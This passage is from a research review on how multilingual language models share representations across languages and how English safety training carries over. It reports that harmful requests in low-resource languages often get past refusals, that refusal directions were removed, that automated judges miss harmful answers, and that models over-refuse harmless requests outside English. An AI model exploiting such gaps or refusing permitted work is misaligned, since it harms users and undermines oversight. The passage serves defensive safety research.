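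In all four models, the important states lay in similar layers for English, German, Dutch and French. One group was at the country's name in the middle layers, and another appeared later, when the model probably retrieves the capital. This suggests that the models follow the same sequence of steps in each language, but a model could use the same layers for two languages and still store the fact in separate directions.

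Blending hidden states tests this more directly. The researchers mixed the states for the same question in two languages, such as Dutch and English:

blend = a × h(Dutch) + (1 − a) × h(English)

If concept and language are independent, the blend keeps Ottawa at every value of a and changes only the language. The models' accuracy on the blends was generally between their accuracies in the two languages, which is consistent with a shared representation of the fact. Capitals are a lenient test, though, because names such as Ottawa are the same in both languages.

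All four models were most likely to answer in English. Schut and colleagues take this as further evidence of an English-centred space, but it resembles Srivastav's result, in which a state halfway between Chinese and English produced English. Schut and colleagues also did not correct for the models' general tendency to answer in English when prompted in another language. The blends without English show that the preference is a matter of degree. Gemma was more likely to answer in German than in French, and in French than in Dutch, and Mixtral was least likely to answer in Dutch.

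## Features, neurons and circuits shared between languages

Patching and steering usually change a whole hidden state, so they reveal little about which parts of a model handle meaning and which handle language. Researchers have looked for those parts among single neurons and among features, which are patterns that can span many neurons. They mostly find that languages share parts in the middle layers and use separate parts in the last layers. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shared parts also connect more directly to English words than to French or Chinese ones.

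### Neurons that respond to one language

Each transformer layer has attention heads and a feed-forward network, whose thousands of neurons process each token position separately. A neuron counts as active on a token if its output is above zero. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages through Llama-2 and recorded how often each neuron was active. They then calculated each language's share of a neuron's total activation rate and used those shares to compute the neuron's entropy over languages, the measure that Bayazit and colleagues later applied to their probes. A neuron active on 60% of French tokens and 5% of the tokens in each of the other six languages has an entropy of 1.78 bits, while one equally active in all seven has 2.81 bits. The team selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy,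 leaving out those rarely active in any language.

In the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, this gave about 23,000 neurons, most of them near the start and end of the model. The second layer had about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 had only about 100 each, and the final four layers had over 1,000 each. Those final layers are roughly where Chinese overtakes English under the logit lens.

English had only 836 language-specific neurons, while each of the other languages had between 4,980 and 6,154. Tang and colleagues suggest that the dominant language needs fewer. But a neuron that is equally active in English and other languages counts as shared, so the low number is consistent with either a space built around English or a language-neutral one. The number may also depend on the method, since *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) found many English-specific neurons in Mistral and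 Vicuna.

When Tang and colleagues switched off the Chinese neurons, GPT-4's average grade for the model's Chinese answers fell from 4.30 to 2.46 out of 10. Switching off random neurons barely changed the grade. Raising the Indonesian neurons to their usual level of activity increased the share of Indonesian questions that the model answered in Indonesian from 40% to 99%.

Switching off neurons labelled as specific to one language can also harm other languages. Switching off the Vietnamese neurons lowered the grade for Spanish answers by 1.02 points and for Vietnamese answers by 0.96. Le and Li (2026) argue in *CRANE* that a neuron can be active in a language without being necessary for it. They selected neurons by their contribution to the model's predictions rather than by their activity, and found that switching these off mainly harmed the intended language, though the neurons still contributed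 to other languages to some extent.

In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) applied the entropy method to 21 languages in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and two sizes of Aya-Expanse, the successor to Aya-23. The language-specific neurons were concentrated in the later layers, with few in the early ones. In Llama 3.1, their number peaked at layers 27 and 28 of 32. These models have larger vocabularies than Llama-2, so their early layers may have fewer word fragments to reassemble, but the study did not test this explanation.

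Swedish and Danish shared about three quarters of their neurons in Llama 3.1. Tibetan, Hindi and Chinese had many more neurons than the languages written in Latin script and shared few with them, so some of these neurons may respond to a script rather than a language.

Gurgurov and colleagues also used the neurons to change the language in which the model answered six simple questions. In Llama 3.1, switching off the neurons for the question's language and boosting those for another language produced an answer in that language up to 55% of the time. When they switched off the neurons for one widely used language after another, the model switched to the next most probable language. The model therefore seems to rank languages, with English first, much as Gemma preferred German to French and French to Dutch when Schut and colleagues blended hidden states.

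Under the logit lens, words in the target language appeared mostly at layers 25 to 30 of Llama 3.1, close to the peak in language-specific neurons. This agreement is useful because the neuron count, unlike the lens, does not depend on the output vocabulary. The lens results match the training data less clearly. The lens decoded some English at nearly every layer of Aya-Expanse, although that model is more multilingual than Llama 3.1.

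### Features, transcoders and attribution graphs

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. The sparse autoencoders that Qian and Scherrer used on Gemma 3 break hidden states down into features. A transcoder, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda studied in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), instead learns to imitate a feed-forward network, producing the same output from the same input with only a few features active at a time.

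In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's feed-forward network and all later ones:

imitated output of layer k = sum over layers j ≤ k of D(j→k) × a(j)

Here, a(j) is the list of feature activities at layer j, and the matrix D(j→k) converts them into a contribution to layer k. The replacement model uses the transcoder in place of the feed-forward networks.

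An attribution graph maps how the features affect one another and the output on a single prompt. The strength of each connection is

effect of feature s on feature t = activity of s × weight from s to t

The effects arriving at a feature add up to its total input. Researchers remove the weaker connections and group features with similar meanings to produce a diagram of the main steps.

The diagram leaves out part of the computation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, tested their best replacement for an 18-layer model on prompts that excluded the easiest predictions, and it gave the same next token as the original model on 50% of them. To study a particular prompt, they add the difference between the two models back in as error nodes, which they cannot interpret. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model, so the diagram shows what information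 moved between tokens but not why. They therefore treat each diagram as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model.

### "The opposite of small" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used this method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites activated shared features for largeness. Other features tracked the language of the prompt, for instance by responding to an opening quotation mark in French text, and helped select the word in that language.

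Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active in all three languages. Only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three simplified graphs, so the circuits overlap but are not identical.

The researchers then replaced one part of the circuit at a time in the original model.

| Part replaced | Location | New features | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Middle layers, last token | "Synonym", from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
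| Operand | Early features, at the word for "small" | "Hot", from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | First few layers, last token | Language features from another prompt | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

These swaps are consistent with the patching results in Llama-2, where the concept and the output language could change independently. They also show that the operation can be changed separately from the word it applies to. But the new operation and operand features both came from English prompts, so the swaps cannot show whether features from a French prompt would have worked equally well. The synonym features also had to be about four times as active as normal before the answer changed, which put the model in an unusual state.

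### Why English is the default

The shared features for largeness often had a stronger direct effect on the English word than on its French or Chinese equivalents. The French and Chinese answers depended more on additional features that promote words in one particular language. English quotation marks had little direct effect on the English answer and worked mainly by suppressing features that would otherwise have suppressed it. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Claude's middle layers use genuinely multilingual features but that English is the default output.

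This would explain the English phase seen with the logit lens without assuming that the model translates, as in the two-axis example from the Llama-2 experiments. But this agreement is only partly independent evidence, because direct effects on output words depend on the same unembedding matrix that the lens uses.

The graphs also cannot rule out an English step. If the model produced the English word "large" and then translated it, a faithful graph should show a chain from smallness to the English word and then to the French one. But *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) finds that, in a toy model whose true computation is known, a cross-layer transcoder can represent a multi-step chain as a sum of direct effects. The usual training penalty for using many features can encourage this. The swaps confirm that the shared features affect the answer, but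 an English word could still come between those features and the output.

It is uncertain how general the circuit is. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they present are the successes. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, reports that several organisations have reproduced many of the original paper's findings in smaller open models. It includes a graph of the French "opposite of small" prompt in Gemma-2-2B, but also reports that error nodes are sometimes too common for researchers to trace the important circuits.

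### Larger models and longer texts

Lindsey and colleagues also measured sharing without building circuits. They took paragraphs on many subjects with their French and Chinese translations, and compared the features active in each version:

overlap = features active in both / features active in either

If two translations of a paragraph each activate 100 features and share 40, the overlap is 40 / 160, or 25%. The baseline was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. Overlap between translations was highest in the middle layers and low at both ends of the model. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025), says that Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that the smaller model does.

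Two models are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences. The result seems to conflict with Lim and colleagues' finding that larger models leaned more towards the question's language, but both could be true if larger models share more features across languages and those features lean less towards English words. The lens would then show less English despite the increased sharing.

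Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic, found that overlap between English and French increased with the length of the text. To check whether longer texts just trigger more accidental activations, they compared the first and last sentences of translated paragraphs. The last sentences overlapped more than the first, whereas in unrelated paragraphs they overlapped less than the first. This suggests that the model builds up a fuller shared representation as it processes more text, so tests with single words may underestimate how much languages share.

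### Training with different amounts of English

Anthropic's experiments cannot show how training on less English would have changed the results. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues trained 12-layer models on text that was 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% English, with the rest divided equally between German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They trained another model on equal amounts of those four languages and no English. All the models used a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of the five languages. Each model is small, with about 178 million parameters, and was trained on about 3.55 billion tokens. The 90% English model was therefore trained on only about 89 million tokens of Arabic, compared with 710 million for the 20% model.

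The team trained cross-layer transcoders on the models' internal activity and gave each feature a multilingual score. The score is the same kind of entropy that Tang and colleagues used, rescaled so that 0 means a feature is active in only one language and 1 means it is equally active in all five. For every mixture, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the end. Llama-3.2-1B followed a similar pattern, but 4-layer models trained on children's stories did not, perhaps because they had too few layers.

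The model without English had the same curve, with its peak at layers 5 and 6. This is strong evidence that a shared space does not require English. But in a model trained mostly on English, the shared space may still favor English, because a feature that is active in all five languages can promote English words more than words in other languages.

Circuits for individual prompts had the same three stages, with exceptions for function words. For example, the models relied mainly on language-specific features to predict the next word after "It was a piece". This fits Schut and colleagues' finding that the lens rarely decodes function words into English.

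In the last layers, a few features were active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in a particular language. When the researchers switched off one language's features and added another's, words in the new language rose sharply in the ranking, but making the right word come first usually took further changes. The dominant language had fewer of these features than the others, in both the small models and Llama. This resembles the low number of English neurons in Llama-2 and again suggests that English needs less of an active signal.

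#### How much of the English advantage remains

Harrasse and colleagues report that the overlap between other languages' features and English ones rises from 77% to 84% as the share of English in training increases. These figures are hard to interpret. They define a feature as belonging to a language if at least half of the text samples that activate it are in that language. Two languages could then share a feature only if each accounted for exactly half of those samples, and such features could hardly produce an overlap of 77%.

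The individual circuits are better evidence. To complete "The opposite of 'men' is", a model needs a group of features that connects men and women. In Arabic, this group was missing from the 90% English model but appeared in the models with 50% English or less. Without it, a competing circuit tended to copy "men" from the prompt. Strengthening the missing group and weakening the copying circuit restored the correct answer. A model can therefore have a shared space before it can use all of that space in every language.

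The gap narrowed as the mixture became more balanced, but English kept an advantage even at 20%. The researchers attribute much of this to tokenization. Although the tokenizer was trained on equal amounts of each language, it split Arabic words into 1.97 tokens on average and English words into 1.53. Of the Arabic tokens, 89% were fragments that were meaningless on their own. The first few layers had to reassemble these words, and the features for the answer then received a weaker signal.

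The results depend on how well the transcoders imitate the models. The team stopped training the transcoders once they explained more than 70% of the variance, so the graphs may omit a substantial part of the computation.

### Which layers control the output language

When Harrasse and colleagues trained the balanced model further on Arabic, Chinese or German, the features changed most in the last layers. This fits a result from Tamo and colleagues, who controlled the output language of Qwen-3-32B by retraining only its last two layers. They trained on questions with reasoning written in the question's language. For comparison, they also retrained all of the layers, or a random selection of them, on the same data. The table gives the results for school maths problems in English, French and Japanese.

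| Layers retrained | Answers in the intended language | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 66.6% |
| All | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| Last two | 99.2% | 86.8% |
| Random selection | 65.9% | 0.1% |

Changing the last two layers worked nearly as well as changing all the layers and involved only about 5% of the parameters. The higher accuracy may come from the reasoning examples rather than from better control of the language. The random selection failed, which suggests that changes elsewhere can damage the computation the answer depends on.

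However, the model may normally select its output language before the last layers. Retraining those layers may only have strengthened their response to information that earlier layers already contain, as the patching results in Llama-2 suggest.

The boundary between the shared and language-specific layers also appears when hidden states are compared directly, without decoding them into vocabulary tokens. Tamo and colleagues compared Qwen-3-32B's hidden states for the same question in English and other languages, and found that the similarity was stable from layer 6 to layer 55 and then began to fall. The target language also starts to rise under the lens at layer 55. Before the drop, the similarity was about 0.99 for French and Spanish, but Holmström and colleagues found equally high values between random hidden states in several models, so the drop is more informative than the high similarity.

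BLOOM-7.1B, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, had similar hidden states across languages in its middle layers, but the lens showed almost no English. This looks like a shared space without an English bias. However, Belrose and colleagues found that the raw lens often returns the input token in BLOOM, so some of the target-language tokens it shows may come from the prompt.

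## Whether safety training in English carries over to other languages

If a model represents a harmful request similarly in English and Bengali, training it to refuse the English version should also change its answer to the Bengali one. The effect should be larger for languages that map well into the shared middle layers than for those the model processes separately.

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, put this prediction into a formula. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the loss, a number that falls as the desired answers become more probable. The gradient lists how strongly each parameter affects the loss. After one small training step on English examples,

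change in Bengali loss ≈ −step size × (English gradient · Bengali gradient)

Suppose a model has two parameters and an English gradient of (3, 1). If the Bengali gradient is (2, 1), the dot product is 7, so a training step on English also improves the Bengali answers. If it is (−1, 3), the dot product is 0 and the Bengali answers stay the same. If it is (−2, 1), the dot product is −5 and the Bengali answers get worse.

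The formula does not depend on whether the shared parts of the model lean towards English words. Successful transfer is therefore evidence that languages share processing, but it is equally consistent with a neutral concept space, an English-leaning one and internal translation. Transfer may also have a trivial cause, since a model that learned to refuse everything would refuse harmful requests in every language.

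### Less toxic text in 17 languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024) reported an early positive result in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt to make the preferred response more probable relative to the other. All 24,576 pairs were in English, and each contained a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of a text.

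They then gave the models about 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, in 17 languages, and sampled 25 short continuations of each. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over the languages.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 55.5% | 21.4% |
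| Llama 3 (8B) | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 (8B) | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models probably improved less because the team updated less than 2% of their parameters, to save memory. When the team trained the small BLOOM model this way, it also stayed more toxic than after full training.

Aya-23 improved no more than the two Llama models, although its middle layers show less English than those of Llama 3.1. Having less English in the middle layers therefore brought no obvious advantage, but these averages also depend on how well the training worked in English. All six models became less fluent by the study's measure, perhaps because a polite continuation of a toxic text is less predictable.

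To explain the transfer, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on toxic English comments and found the 100 feed-forward neurons in mGPT whose output vectors were most closely aligned with the classifier's toxic direction. Of these, 36 were active when the model continued toxic English prompts. Several promoted related words in many languages, such as sexual terms in English, Spanish and Russian. Reducing the activity of all 36 lowered the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO also reduced their activity in every language.

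The intervention provides direct evidence that toxic text in many languages depends on neurons identified with English data. The evidence linking these neurons to DPO's effect is weaker, because Li and colleagues did not restore the neurons' activity after training to see whether the toxicity returned, and they studied the neurons only in mGPT. Avoiding toxic words also differs from recognising and refusing harmful requests, where earlier studies had found limited transfer between languages.

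### Similarity between languages as a predictor

If English safety training carries over through shared representations, it should help most in languages whose representations are closest to those of English. Li and colleagues measured this closeness with 200 toxic prompts and their translations. At each layer of mGPT, they checked how often the hidden state for a prompt in another language was closest to that of its English translation. They then compared this rate with the percentage drop in toxicity.

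The correlation between alignment and improvement across languages was 0.73 in mGPT, 0.78 in Llama-2, and 0.59 and 0.66 in the small and large BLOOM models. Alignment therefore accounts for between a third and three fifths of the variation in improvement among languages. In mGPT, Spanish, Dutch and other Romance and Germanic languages had high alignment and large improvements, while Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least.

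This fits the prediction but does not test it, because the languages also differ in other ways. The four that improved least have the least text in mGPT's training data, and most of the well-aligned languages share vocabulary, script and word order with English. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) found that when models learned a task from examples in the prompt, internal alignment correlated with transfer much more strongly than linguistic similarity did. This gives some reason to think that alignment matters beyond similarity between languages, but the study did not involve safety training.

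*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that refusal directions from English and Belarusian worked broadly in other languages, while those from Bashkir and Tajik had little effect anywhere. Transfer depended on whether the model already refused harmful requests in the source language. How closely the directions aligned did not reliably predict whether they would transfer.

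### Refusal training in Llama 3.1

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested refusals in 12 European languages. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 that answered most harmful requests because other developers had removed the refusal direction. They used DPO to make refusals more probable than harmful answers, and varied the languages of the training examples.

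The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on 1,400 test requests per language. The better-resourced group is English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The other group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training data | Examples | 8B, better-resourced | 8B, others | 70B, better-resourced | 70B, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
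| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six better-resourced languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Safety training on English examples alone removed most of the harmful answers in every language, but the results for the 70-billion-parameter model still differed widely between languages. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 89% to 2% in Polish, but only from 73% to 20% in Slovenian and from 72% to 14% in Slovak. Training on all 12 languages lowered the Slovenian rate to 1.5%.

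Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is not enough. Their results for the larger model support this, but the smaller model gave fewer harmful answers after English-only training than after training on all 12 languages (2.5% against 3.5% on average).

#### Safe replies in the wrong language

After English-only training, the 8-billion-parameter model had a low harmful-answer rate, but it also became less likely to answer Slovak and German requests in the same language. The share of Slovak requests answered in Slovak fell from 74% to 23%, and the share of German requests answered in German fell from 88% to 45%. Spanish and Portuguese stayed above 99%. The harmful-answer rate does not measure this failure, because a refusal counts as safe even if the user cannot read it.

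English-only data is one cause of wrong-language replies, but not the only one. After training on all 12 languages, the small model answered only 22% of the French requests in French. The 70-billion-parameter model rarely replied in the wrong language under any training mix. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024), an earlier study, also linked wrong-language replies to English-centred instruction and preference training.

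These replies fit the evidence that models handle content and output language partly separately. Training can teach a model to refuse while making it less reliable at choosing which language to reply in. But nobody patched or steered the retrained models to find out where in the model the language changed.

#### English to Latvian and back

The team also trained 12 versions of the smaller model, each on the same number of examples in a different language. After training on English, the model gave harmful answers to 6% of the Latvian requests, down from 54%. After training on Latvian, it still gave harmful answers to 35% of the English requests, down from 75%. For seven of the 11 other languages, including Latvian, English examples worked better than examples in the language being tested.

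The gradient formula does not predict this asymmetry, because swapping the two languages leaves the product of their gradients unchanged. One small step on Latvian should therefore help English as much as one on English helps Latvian. But real training takes many steps, and the model may learn less from Latvian examples because it is less capable in Latvian.

Poor training examples could also contribute. In a manual check, the reviewer judged the supposedly harmful answer to be dangerous in 93 of 100 English pairs but only 63 of 100 Latvian ones. The figure for French was also 63, yet training in French transferred almost as well as training in English. A shared space centred on English could also explain the asymmetry, but this experiment cannot distinguish this from better knowledge of English.

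These numbers may also overstate transfer from English, because Meta had trained Llama 3.1 for safety in several languages before other developers removed the refusals. The English examples may have reactivated a multilingual mechanism rather than created one, so they might achieve less in a model with no earlier safety training.

### When little carries over

Safety training in English does not always carry over, even to a widely used language closely tied to English in training data. *AI Safety Lost in Translation* (2026) fine-tuned several models on English safety examples and tested them in Italian. In some cases safety in Italian did not improve, and some models became less safe. Fine-tuning on both languages repeatedly did worse than other methods. In another experiment, Llama 3.1 had improved much more in Italian, but that experiment used preference pairs and models that had previously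 been able to refuse.

For languages with much less training data, the hidden states themselves suggest little transfer. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, compared harmful and safe prompts in English, Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For each language, they subtracted the average hidden state for safe prompts from the average for harmful ones. They then calculated how much of the English difference reappeared in the other language:

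retained share = (English difference · other difference) / (English difference · English difference)

A share of 100% means that harmful prompts in the other language move the hidden state as far along the English direction as harmful English prompts do. At layer 16 of Mistral, Llama and Qwen 2.5, the share for literal translations was between −7% and 9% in 11 of 12 cases, and 27% for Swahili in Llama. Rewriting the prompts to suit local culture barely changed most of these figures, so cultural references are unlikely to be the main problem.

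These low shares are consistent with a lack of transfer, but they are correlations in already trained models. Oppong and colleagues did not train a model on English examples and measure what changed. A model could also use a different direction to recognise harm in Hausa and still refuse.

### Caution that spreads unevenly

A model may give fewer harmful answers because it has learned to recognise harm or merely because it has become more cautious. To distinguish the two, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, used harmless requests that look dangerous. They trained two versions of Qwen3-8B on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions, adding 20,000 English safety examples for one and 20,000 ordinary instructions in six languages for the other.

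GPT-5-mini compared replies from the models with and without safety training. It rated the reply from the version without safety training as better 57.9% of the time in English, but only 41.5% in Chinese, 43.8% in Vietnamese, 41.4% in Arabic and 39.5% in Thai. The loss of helpfulness was therefore greatest in English, even though the version without safety training had been trained more in the other four languages, which should have raised its percentages there.

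The training seems to have transferred only partly, with much of its effect confined to the language of the examples. Yoon and colleagues think the safety behaviour was less active in the other languages. Because the judge could also declare a tie, a figure of 50% would not necessarily mean that nothing was lost, and we cannot tell from the figures how much caution carried over.

In two released models, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B, safety training gave similar protection in all six languages tested but reduced helpfulness more outside English than in it. On the hardest prompts, most of this loss came from outright refusals. On the others, the safety-trained models usually answered but gave less useful detail. The companies have not published the language mix of their safety data, so these results can't establish what training on English examples alone would do.

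### Do the shared parts carry the training?

Miao and colleagues tested the proposed mechanism more directly in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They identified neurons that contribute to refusals and traced the connections between them across layers, calling these connections safety pathways. They then looked for the parts that each language's pathways share with the English ones.

Researchers replaced the activity of these shared components in Llama and Qwen with its average on harmless prompts. On translated harmful requests, Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from 31% to 53% and Qwen's from 33% to 92%. Changing the same number of randomly chosen components moved either rate by less than one percentage point. Refusals in other languages therefore depend on components that the models also use to refuse in English, but this does not show that English training created those components.

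A training experiment gives more mixed support. Researchers updated only the English safety pathways, less than 1% of the parameters, using examples in English and other languages. On MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in many languages, this lowered Gemma's harmful-answer rate from 10.9% to 2.5%, while updating random pathways lowered it only to 9.6%. Llama's rate fell from 31.9% to 5.0% with the English pathways and to 9.0% with random ones. Most of Llama's improvement therefore did not require updating the English pathways specifically.

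*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) suggests why safety training may transfer only partly between languages that share features. In Llama and Gemma, languages shared the most safety features in the middle layers, but the safety signals were strongest in the late layers. In those layers, English features had the least overlap with those of other languages. Training that mainly changes late layers could improve refusals more in English than in Hindi or Indonesian. However, the paper describes existing features and does not track them through training.

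The parts of a model that languages share could also spread harmful behaviour from one language to another. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* tests this by fine-tuning the Tiny Aya models on harmful English text and evaluating them in eight languages.

### How much non-English data is enough?

A language may need no safety examples of its own if the model is trained on enough of them in other languages. Miao and colleagues left one language at a time out of Gemma's training data and then tested the model in that language. On MultiJail, the harmful-answer rate fell from 13.7% to 2.9% in Nepali and from 10.2% to 1.9% in Korean. The rate fell less in Bengali, from 13.0% to 7.3%.

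Training on English examples alone lowered Gemma's average rate over five languages from 12.3% to 3.9%, and adding examples in other languages lowered it to 2.3%. The additional languages mattered more in Qwen3, where the rate was 23.4% after English-only training and 8.3% when they were included. It is unclear whether English-only training helped Qwen3 at all, since the study gives starting rates between 15% and 44%, partly because it averages over different sets of languages.

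None of these results gives a minimum number of examples. In the Llama 3.1 experiments, each added language also added training examples, so the 70-billion-parameter model may have improved partly because it was trained on 12 times as many. A fairer comparison would keep the total number of examples fixed and replace some of the English ones with Slovenian ones.

Safety training in other languages may not require translated answers. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* adds a term to the training loss that makes a model's representations of the same prompt in different languages more similar. It needs translated prompts but no safe answers written in the low-resource languages, and it reports better safety across several models with little loss of general ability. This comes closer to testing the mechanism than a correlation does, because the method deliberately changes the alignment between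 languages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) also trains without supplied answers, using 2,800 questions in each of ten languages.

For reasoning models, translating only the question may leave out the most useful part, the reasoning. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* (Al Sahili, 2026), a five-week project, tested the assumption that models "think in English" and so need only translated prompts. Safety training with translated reasoning worked better than English-only training, often even when the test was in English.

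## Why refusals are less reliable in some languages

According to *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), two research teams found in 2023 that chatbots such as GPT-4 answered harmful requests more often in languages with little training data. Leading commercial models now refuse reliably in several widely used languages, but some open models still answer most harmful requests in languages such as Yoruba and Tajik. Refusal in these models seems to depend on much the same direction in their internal activations in every language, but harmful requests in some languages barely trigger it.

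### Refusal rates by language

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by government AI institutes from eight countries and the European Union. In early 2025, the institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to override a model's instructions. Native speakers checked the translations, and human annotators judged whether each answer was relevant and avoided enabling harm.

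On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7% (the report does not identify which is which). Most languages did slightly worse than English, but all came within about 10 to 15% of it. Mandarin and Japanese also lagged, so the gap was not limited to languages with little training data. French was within about one point of English. On privacy, the best non-English language scored higher than English, by 8 points in one model and 14 in the other. The weakest results came from prompts that tried to override instructions, where only about half the answers in Japanese, Korean and Swahili were acceptable for at least one of the models.

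These rates measure acceptable answers, which aren't always refusals. In French, the models refused about 60% of the prompts, and more than 80% of their other answers were also acceptable. The models also didn't always answer in the language of the prompt. One model replied to half of the Cantonese prompts in English and to another 42% in Mandarin, so its Cantonese results are weak evidence of what it would write in Cantonese.

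Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found a much wider range. They used Google Translate to put 572 harmful English requests into 13 other languages, translated the models' answers back into English, and classified them with WildGuard, a moderation model. The table shows the percentage of requests each model did not refuse, for nine of the 14 languages.

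| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Russian | 3.8% | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| Arabic | 6.1% | 16.3% | 3.8% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

The number of speakers does not explain the Yoruba result. Yoruba has about 47 million native speakers and Polish about 40 million, but Llama 3.1 refused all but 9.1% of the Polish requests.

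Ivanova extended the test to three more languages in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, using Qwen2.5-14B. The model failed to refuse 4.9% of the requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. *AfriGuard* (2026) likewise reports low refusal rates for unsafe prompts in most of the ten African languages tested, and higher rates when the same prompts were in English.

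Newer commercial models do better, although their makers publish fewer details. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives results for harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The model's answers did not facilitate the harm 94.67% of the time without a system prompt and 99.53% of the time with the instructions Anthropic uses in its consumer app. Both figures pool all seven languages, so they would not show a gap between languages. *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's results for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences between these languages. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of harmful requests in nine combinations of English, Spanish and Chinese.

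All of these languages have plenty of training text, so the results don't show whether the same models would refuse as reliably in Yoruba or Tajik.

### What the grading misses

WildGuard's rates for the open models count every answer that is not a refusal, including vague or incoherent ones. In Belarusian, Qwen2.5-14B failed to refuse about 24% of the harmful requests, but only about 16% counted as successful attacks under a second measure. The annotators in the joint test saw more meaningless text in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili than in other languages. The 92% for Tajik is therefore good evidence that the model rarely refuses, but it may overstate how often it gives useful help with harmful requests.

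Automated grading can also miss harmful answers. For the joint test, Japanese annotators and a language model both graded 400 Japanese answers from each of the two models.

| | Refusals: people | Refusals: automated judge | Unacceptable: people | Unacceptable: automated judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 152 | 67 | 81 | 41 |
| Model 2 | 224 | 150 | 30 | 11 |

The automated judge missed about half of the first model's unacceptable answers and nearly two thirds of the second's. It never rejected an answer that the annotators accepted. Vij and colleagues found that, across languages, it often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful details. In Farsi, it recognized refusals only at the beginning of an answer, but the models often gave an explanation before refusing.

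The judge's labels differed from human labels 18.9% of the time in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 8.3% in French. An automated comparison can therefore make a language look less safe than it is if the judge misses refusals, or safer if it misses harmful details. *AfriGuard* found higher refusal rates in African languages when it replaced a standard evaluator with its own, perhaps because the new one did not cut off longer texts.

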